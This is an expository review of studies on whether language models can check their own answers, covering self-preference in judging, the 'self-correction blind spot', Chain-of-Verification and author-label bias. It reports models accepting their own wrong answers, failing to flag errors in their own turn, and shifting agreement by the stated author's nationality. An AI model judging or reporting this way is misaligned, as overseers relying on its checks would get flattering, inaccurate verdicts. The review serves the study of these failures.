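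Comparing models before and after their later training gives some support to this explanation. That training raised solving accuracy by an average of 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. Afterward, both families accepted more of their own wrong answers, although they also rejected fewer of their right ones. They got better at judging other families' answers, so they hadn't lost the general ability to find errors.

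Lu and colleagues also point out that this training concentrates a model's probability on fewer answers. A solver told to try again may therefore repeat its earlier answer. That would explain why repeated attempts give disappointing results, but by itself it doesn't explain why the judge accepts a wrong answer the first time.

### Judges that resemble the solver

If judges miss errors that they would make themselves, they should accept more wrong answers from models whose solutions resemble their own. Lu and colleagues tested this with 12 models, which formed 24 pairs from the same model family and 108 from different families. For each pair, they converted both models' solutions to every problem into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measured how close the lists were.

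False acceptance rose with similarity both within and across model families. Across families, verifier gain fell with similarity, but within families the gains were too small to show a clear pattern.

One objection is that two strong models will write similar solutions because both are usually right, and a strong model's remaining errors are hard for any judge to catch. Lu and colleagues partly addressed this with a second measure. They averaged the log probabilities that a judge assigned to the tokens in a solver's output, then subtracted that solver's average across all judges. This removes whatever makes a solver's text predictable to every judge, such as short answers in a standard format. Judges still accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose text was more predictable to them than to other judges, and the relationship was steeper across model families than within them.

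This suggests choosing a judge that writes differently from the solver, and doesn't merely carry a different brand name.

### Facts and mathematics

The nine benchmarks fall into two groups. On two sets of maths problems (GSM8K and AIME), Sudoku, and a type of logic puzzle called 3SAT, models were much better at judging than their solving accuracy would suggest, and judging brought larger gains in all three settings. Gains were smaller, whichever model judged, on the benchmarks that require knowledge of common sense, social sciences, or natural science up to graduate level. They were also smaller on matrix multiplication, although it doesn't test factual knowledge.

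Lu and colleagues attribute the split to whether there is a shortcut for checking an answer. Anyone can check a completed Sudoku by looking for repeated digits, which takes far less work than filling it in. But checking the answer "kinase" to a question about which enzyme a drug blocks takes the same knowledge as answering the question, so seeing the answer is little help to a judge without that knowledge.

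So the results most relevant to fact-checking are also the weakest. The knowledge questions were also multiple-choice, so a judge could pick its own option and see whether the answer matched, but a sentence in a biography doesn't come with a list of options.

### Liking one's own answers or missing one's own errors

Lu and colleagues' averages don't fully separate the effects of how lenient a judge is, how convincing an author's errors are, and whether the judge and author are the same model. *Verification Mirage* estimates these effects separately, using six fairly small models that take images as well as text and five sets of questions about medical images. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers.

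All six models then judged the same 20,394 wrong answers without being told which model had written each one. The odds that a judge accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if it had written the answer itself, after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each author's answers were. A judge that accepted 60% of comparable errors by other models would therefore accept between 78% and 93% of its own.

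A judge might do this because it fails to detect its own mistakes, or because it favours its own answers whether they are right or wrong. To find out which, the researchers had the models judge a further 1,200 answers, half of them right. The table shows how many percentage points more often each judge accepted its own answers than other models' answers, after similar adjustments.

| Judge | Wrong answers | Right answers | Difference |
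|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 14.0 | 13.1 | 0.8 |
| Gemma 4 | 36.0 | 10.0 | 26.0 |
| Phi-4 | 5.8 | 12.9 | −7.1 |
| MedGemma | 13.0 | 14.0 | −1.0 |
| Lingshu | 18.7 | 4.8 | 13.9 |
| HuatuoGPT | 18.1 | 8.1 | 10.0 |
| Average | 17.6 | 10.5 | 7.1 |

Every judge favoured its own answers in both columns. On average, the preference was 7.1 points stronger for wrong answers (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0). The researchers conclude that general self-preference can't fully explain why the judges accept their own errors.

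That conclusion is less certain than the average makes it seem. Gemma 4 contributes much of the difference, and the other five models average only 3.3 points. Judges also accept most right answers anyway, which leaves less room to favour their own. A preference that doubles the odds of acceptance raises a 90% acceptance rate to about 95%, but a 60% rate to 75%. In a comparison of odds instead of percentage points, four of the six models showed no extra preference for their own wrong answers, and no single model's result was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A general preference for their own answers, right or wrong, may therefore explain most of the effect.

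If a judge adds the same bonus to the score of every answer it wrote, it will accept more of its own errors but still rank its right answers above its wrong ones as well as before. Its AUROC on its own answers doesn't change, and a stricter cut-off fixes the problem. No cut-off will help if the judge can't tell its own errors from its right answers. A uniform bonus can also explain how models accept many of their own errors even though Xiao and colleagues found that they predict their own and others' correctness about equally well.

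Some of the errors in *Verification Mirage* do seem to occur because a model can't recognize its own mistakes. When a model answered the question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it gave the same error or a compatible one 79% of the time, so seeing the proposed answer evidently hadn't misled it.

The researchers' remedy, MirageCheck, keeps the same model but gives it a narrower task. The model answers the question afresh and turns any disagreement with the first answer into a neutral question about the image, such as which side a mark is on. It then looks at the image with both answers hidden, writes down what it sees, and decides which answer those notes support. On average, this cut the share of wrong answers accepted from about 73% with plain judging to 40%. But the published averages imply that the share of right answers accepted also fell, from about 84% to 62%. Balanced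 accuracy, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, rose only from 56% to 61%, where guessing gives 50%.

Medical images seem to be an especially hard case. In a smaller comparison, the share of their wrong answers that models accepted was 22 to 34 percentage points lower for everyday images than for medical ones. The exact rates therefore may not apply to written facts.

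### When the judge's own errors are the easiest to find

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied much stronger models on olympiad-level mathematics. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions to 80 recent competition problems, most of them proofs. Experts spent more than 500 hours marking all 1,860 steps. They marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked adequate support or relied on an earlier mistake.

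The three models then judged each other's steps and their own. Gemini's judgments were consistent with self-preference. It accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions but 85.1% of those in GPT-5's, and it was worst at catching errors in its own work.

However, GPT-5 was also worst at catching Gemini's errors and did better on its own errors. Gemini may therefore miss its own errors mostly because they are hard to catch, rather than because it made them.

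Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver of the three, was better at finding its own errors than those of the two stronger models, which is the opposite of what self-preference would predict. Its errors were the easiest for every judge to catch. Pandit and colleagues note that this agrees with *Variation in Verification*, which found that weaker models make errors that are easier to detect.

The judge's strength mattered more than whose work it was judging. The overall scores imply that GPT-5 and Gemini each accepted about 21% of wrong steps, Claude about 56%, and the older Llama 3.3 70B about 90%. Weak judges err in one direction on this test: they approve nearly everything, often including a claim that the solution proves for only one case.

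### Whether to bring in an outside judge

An outside judge helps only if it is good enough. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain had two models write eight solutions to each of 86 competition problems and then choose one. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one right answer on 47 of the problems (54.7%) but chose a right one on only 36 (41.9%).

As one would expect, replacing the model's own choice with that of a stronger model from another family raised accuracy by 3.5 points, while using a weaker outside model lowered it by 2.3 points. The experiment used 86 problems, so these changes amount to three and two problems, too few to estimate the size of either effect precisely.

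*Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers* (2025) reports that a general-purpose scoring model brought little benefit when it judged answers from solvers specially trained for particular reasoning tasks. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between the solvers' answers and those the judge was trained on. Its solution is to train one model to both solve problems and assess its own answers. Familiarity with a solver's answers can therefore help a judge as well as mislead it, particularly if training rewards accurate verdicts.

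Having a model write a formal test of its own answer doesn't make the check independent either. *Cross-Family Symbolic Verification for Contamination-Robust Selective Prediction on LLM Math Reasoning* examined a set-up in which one model writes both a solution and the statements that check it, so an error in the solution can reappear in the check. The false acceptance rate was 13.8% overall, rising from 1.4% on the easiest maths problems to 30.8% on the hardest. The paper proposes that a model from another family write the test after reading only the problem, so that it can't copy a mistake from the solution.

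### Is judging easier than producing?

Much of the hope for self-checking comes from the idea that recognising a right answer is easier than finding one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this idea for pretrained models in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

They imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones, drawn as often as they occur in the training data, and half are errors picked uniformly at random from the set E of all plausible errors. The model's own probabilities serve as the classifier. It labels a statement valid if the model would generate it with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The theorem is

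generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures one kind of miscalibration, which Kalai and colleagues argue is small after pretraining.

The proof considers the classifier's two kinds of mistake. The first is labeling an error as valid, which happens only when the model generates that error with a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|. So if the classifier passes 10% of all possible errors, the model must generate those errors at least 10% of the time. The second is rejecting valid statements. If the rejected statements make up 20% of the training text, a calibrated model must put about 20% of its probability on statements below the threshold. The valid ones among these can account for very little of it, at most |V|/|E|, so nearly all of it goes to errors. Altogether, the model generates errors about 30% of the time,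 which is twice the classifier's error rate of 15%, the average of 10% and 20%.

The correction |V|/|E| is tiny for birthdays, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. But a true-or-false question has only one possible error, so this form of the theorem gives no useful limit.

By contrast, *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* found that models are often less accurate at judging solutions than at solving problems, across multiple-choice reasoning, programming and multi-step problems. The models were better at accepting right solutions than at rejecting wrong ones, and they missed small errors in otherwise correct solutions. Giving them explicit marking criteria helped.

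Both results can hold because the model would never make most of the theorem's random errors. Suppose a model gives someone's true birthday a probability of 60% and one wrong date 40%. The classifier accepts both dates and rejects the other 363, so it wrongly accepts only one in 364 random wrong dates. But that date is the only wrong answer the model generates, so the classifier's false acceptance rate on the model's own errors is 100%.

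The theorem is also about the probabilities a pretrained model assigns, while *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* is about judgements of candidate solutions. A chatbot's written verdict on an answer may not match the probabilities it would assign to that answer, and its training after pretraining may have made δ large.

Comparing a model's solving and judging scores can mislead too. Pandit and colleagues found that each of their three models judged a larger share of its own steps correctly than it had written correctly, and they take this as a sign that judging tends to be easier. But a model that approves all its own steps gets the same score for judging as for solving, and it would need to catch only one wrong step, without rejecting a correct one, to score higher at judging.

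*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) also reports that models are better verifiers than solvers. It measures verifying ability by the uncertainty of the answer a model selects from several attempts. The selection procedure favours answers with low uncertainty, so the advantage is partly built into the measure. A model can also be very certain of a wrong birthday, so lower uncertainty doesn't show that it has become better at finding errors.

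## The same error presented as the model's own or as someone else's

One model's mistakes may be harder to spot than another's. Researchers can rule out this explanation by keeping the words the same and changing only who appears to have written them, as Tsui (2025) did with wrong answers in *Self-Correction Bench*.

### An error in the model's turn or in the user's message

A chat model receives a conversation as one long text, with markers showing which parts came from the user and which from the model. Whoever runs the model can therefore insert words it never produced into its turn and have it continue from there.

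One of Tsui's questions is "What is the answer of 1 + 1?" In one version, the user asks this and the model's turn already contains "The answer is 3." The model ended its turn without adding anything. In the other version, the user's message contains both the question and "The answer is 3." The model replied that the answer is 2, so it had the knowledge to correct the error in its own turn but didn't use it.

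Tsui calls this gap the self-correction blind spot and measures it as

blind spot = 1 − A_model / A_user

where A_model is how often the model reaches the right answer after an error in its own turn, and A_user is how often it does so after the same error in the user's message. One model in the study was right 36.3% of the time with the errors in its own turn and 55.6% with them in the user's message, so its blind spot was 1 − 0.363/0.556, or about 0.35. A value of 0 means that the placement makes no difference, and 1 means that the model never recovers from errors in its own turn. A negative value means that it recovers from those more often than from the user's.

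The main test covered 14 models that don't reason at length before answering. The trivial questions were like the one above. For the school maths problems, GPT-4.1 put a mistake into a correct solution. The harder problems came with real mistakes by language models, though not necessarily by the model being tested. The table shows how often, on average, the models reached the right answer.

| Questions | Error in user's message | Error in model's turn | Error in model's turn, followed by "Wait" |
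|---|---|---|---|
| 286 trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| 1,313 school maths problems | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| 448 harder maths problems | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The blind spot averaged 64.5%, but models differed widely. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of the errors in its own turn and Qwen3 14B from 0.4%. Two commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had average blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%. Tsui also tested four models on logic puzzles and on tracking shuffled objects. Their blind spots averaged 62.8%, so the effect isn't limited to maths.

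### "Wait" and the training data

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. On the trivial questions, the models then did better than when the error was in the user's message. But every answer in this test is wrong, so a word that makes a model reconsider everything can only help. With ordinary answers, it might also lead the model to abandon some correct ones.

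Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples that companies use to turn pretrained models into chatbots. These are mostly polished answers. In five common datasets of this kind, the median example contains no words such as "Wait" or "However" that often introduce a correction. In two datasets of text by reasoning models, the medians are 30 and 170 such words.

To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of written-out reasoning, and its blind spot fell by 76.0% on average. On the school maths problems, it fell from 0.97 to the 0.35 calculated above. Accuracy after errors in the model's own turn rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. Part of the drop in the blind spot, however, came from accuracy after errors in the user's message falling from 65.2% to 55.6%. If that accuracy had stayed at 65.2%, the blind spot would have been 0.44. More than 98% of the training examples had nothing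 to do with maths, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of reconsidering.

Reasoning models already do this, and their blind spots are small or negative. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek trained on reasoning got 91.6% of the school maths problems right after errors in its own turn and 88.9% after errors in the user's message, a blind spot of −0.03. Averaged over the three sets, Qwen3 32B recovered from 4.5% of the errors in its own turn with its reasoning mode off and 89.4% with it on. The 64.5% average therefore doesn't apply to the many current models that reason before they answer.

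### Who wrote it or where it stands

The two versions differ in where the error appears in the conversation as well as in who seems to have made it. After a user's message, the model has to start a new reply, but if "The answer is 3." is already in its own turn, the reply looks finished and the most natural continuation is to stop. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of the writer's role from the effect of the error's position.

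Tsui also measured the average difference between the model's hidden states for the two versions at the last token of the error. While Llama 3.1 8B processed errors in its own turn, Tsui shifted its hidden state toward the one for a user's message. On the school maths problems, this raised accuracy from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%, while a random shift of the same size raised it only to 2.8%. So the way the model represents the two versions affects whether it corrects the error. "Wait" hardly moves the hidden state in this direction, so it must work in some other way.

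Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a mathematical explanation. They use a number ρ to describe whether a small disturbance in the hidden state grows or fades as the model continues writing. According to their theory, a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1, so that errors don't fade. A word such as "Wait" triggers a correction if

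κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

where κ measures how much the word changes the hidden state, on a scale from 0 to 1.

For a model with a blind spot, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so practically any word should work. Petrova and Vejsiu concede that the threshold is then vacuous. They still explain the effect of "Wait" by setting ρ to 0.95, a value at which their theory predicts no blind spot. Their proof also treats a user's error as fixed text and a model's error as a disturbance in its hidden state, but Tsui inserted both as fixed text.

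The paper's measurements are also inconsistent. One table gives an average blind spot of 64.5% for four models without any correction method. Another lists the same models at 64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%, which average 36%. The paper offers a hypothesis about the cause but gives no good reason to believe it.

### Errors that models make on their own

A model would hardly ever write "1 + 1 = 3" on its own, so Tsui also collected mistakes that three small models had made and failed to correct. Tsui then showed each model its own mistakes in a user message. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

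Some of these mistakes were factual. Qwen2.5 7B corrected 4 of 76 (5.3%), and Llama 3.1 8B corrected 14 of 130 (10.8%). Tsui treats such figures as a minimum for the share of mistakes that a model had the knowledge to catch. But some of the corrections may be due to chance. The models had answered all of these questions wrong, and almost any change to the prompt will turn a few wrong answers into right ones.

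This effect is much smaller than the main result suggests, probably because a model's real mistakes are harder for it to detect than inserted ones, as in Cohen and colleagues' cross-examinations.

### When someone asks for a check

In Tsui's test, nobody asks the model to check for an error in its own turn. The test therefore measures whether the model corrects itself spontaneously, not how accurately it would judge the error if asked. A fact-checker asks for a verdict and usually pastes the claim into a new message. The claim is then in the user's turn whoever wrote it, so this kind of blind spot shouldn't arise. Models are also biased toward their own answers when asked to judge them, but that is a separate problem, since it appears even when nothing in the prompt identifies the author.

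In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether attribution still matters when a model is asked to look for errors. They inserted a wrong step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and told the model to audit that reasoning and point out any wrong result. In other versions, they also repeated the step word for word as a user message, a tool output, or a record in the system's memory. They tested 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems in each.

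In 10 of the 12, at least one of these labels led the model to reject the wrong step significantly more often. On maths problems, GPT-4o rejected the wrong step 40% of the time when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning and 90% when it also appeared as a user's message. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 53% and 93%.

Repeating a step inside the model's own reasoning, a control for the attention that repetition draws, raised the rejection rate by only 7 points. Setting the step apart visually explains more of the gain. Qwen2.5 72B rejected 17% of the wrong steps without repetition, 40% when the repeated step stood between two neutral tags, and 70% when the tags labeled it as a memory record.

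The models' final answers didn't change significantly, though 30 problems per combination may be too few to detect a moderate change. The models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the wrong step. So attribution mainly affected whether they reported the error, which matters to a fact-checker who needs to know which claim is false. Chen and colleagues used only problems on which the model had ignored the error before being asked for an audit, so the gains would probably be smaller on randomly selected problems.

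A simpler way to separate a text from its author is to open a new conversation. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 programs, documents and presentation scripts, inserted 150 errors into them, and had the same model review the results. The F1 score was 28.6% in a new conversation and 27.1% in the original one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model found 48% of the factual errors in a new conversation and 50% in the original.

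The new conversation clearly outperformed only a second review in the original conversation, which scored 21.7%. The data are also doubtful. Song excluded one run because most of its supposed findings appeared word for word in the script that created the results files, and couldn't verify the other runs. An earlier version of the paper reported that the new conversation did significantly better than a single review in the original conversation.

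### Answering questions without seeing the draft

A checker can also hide a claim from the model instead of relabelling it. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023), a model drafts an answer, writes questions that would test the draft's facts, answers them, and revises the draft. In the paper's example, ChatGPT includes Hillary Clinton in a list of politicians born in New York. When asked separately where she was born, it answers Chicago, so the final list leaves her out.

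They tested several versions with Llama 65B. In the simplest, the model writes and answers the questions with its draft still in the prompt, so it may repeat the draft's mistakes. In the "factored" version, it answers each question in a separate prompt that doesn't contain the draft. A further version adds a step in which the model compares each answer with the draft and marks any inconsistency. The table shows the share of supported facts in biographies (FActScore).

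| Method | FActScore | Facts per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9% | 16.6 |
| Questions answered with the draft in view | 60.8% | 12.8 |
| Questions answered without the draft | 63.7% | 11.7 |
| Questions answered without the draft, then compared with it | 71.4% | 12.3 |

Hiding the draft added about 3 points, and the explicit comparison added nearly 8. The full method removed mostly false statements. The averages imply that unsupported facts per biography fell from about 7.3 to 3.5, while supported facts fell only from 9.3 to 8.8.

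The method removed a larger share of the correct answers when the task was to list people, such as politicians born in Boston. At best, it raised the share of correct names from 17% to 36%. The average number of wrong names per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but correct names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38.

Only about 17% of the names in the original lists were right, but the model answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly, so it had information that it hadn't used when writing the lists. Checking may not always be that much easier, because recalling where one politician was born is simpler than thinking of several born in the same city.

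The wording of the questions also matters. On a harder set of lists, 22% of the names were correct with open questions and 19% with yes-or-no questions. Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with the claim in a yes-or-no question, whether or not it was true. A question like "Was she born in New York?" repeats the claim to the model, unlike the open question "Where was she born?"

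Like cross-examination, the method would also work on text someone else wrote, and it fails if the model repeats the same wrong answer. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that without outside data, a model may confirm incorrect responses, especially in specialised fields such as engineering. In the biography test, a system that searched for evidence still did better on very rare facts.

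### Naming the author

People who ask a model to check a claim from elsewhere often tell it who made the claim, as DeVerna and colleagues did. This can change how the model judges the same words.

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) measured how much a statement's stated source changes a model's agreement with it. They had o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and a Mistral model each write 50 short statements on each of 24 topics, such as vaccine mandates, healthcare systems and the war in Ukraine. All four models then rated their agreement with each of the 4,800 statements from 0 to 1, once without a source and nine times with a label such as "a person", "a person from China" or "Mistral, a LLM from France", for a total of 192,000 ratings. Most of the labels were false.

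Without a source, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of judge and author. Labelling the author as a person from China lowered it for all four judges, most of all for DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, whose ratings fell by 6.2 points out of 100. The drop was larger on the three topics in international politics:

| Judge | Change in agreement for "a person from China", compared with no source |
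|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −24.4 points |
| Grok 2 | −14.2 points |
| Mistral | −4.5 points (not significant) |
| o3-mini | −2.6 points |

DeepSeek Reasoner rated a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its stated reason was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2 similarly rated a statement in favour of universal public healthcare at 95% for "a person" and 0% for "a person from the USA". These ratings seem to reflect whether the view was typical of the supposed author instead of whether the model agreed with it.

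Labelling the text as written by a language model made much less difference. It lowered agreement by 0.3 to 0.9 points for three judges and raised it by 0.6 for o3-mini. When the label was the judge's own name, agreement also fell slightly for every judge except o3-mini. So the judges did not generally agree more with text labelled as their own, although a model may not always recognise its own name in a prompt.

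Germani and Spitale studied ratings of opinions, and the effect might be far smaller for a factual claim, such as a date or a birthplace. Political fact-checking is closer to what they tested, since many political claims are disputed and come from people with well-known views. A press release on idw, a German science news service, recommends running the same check with and without the source and treating a different result as a warning sign. This doesn't work for a claim like "I voted against the bill", which nobody can check without knowing who said it.
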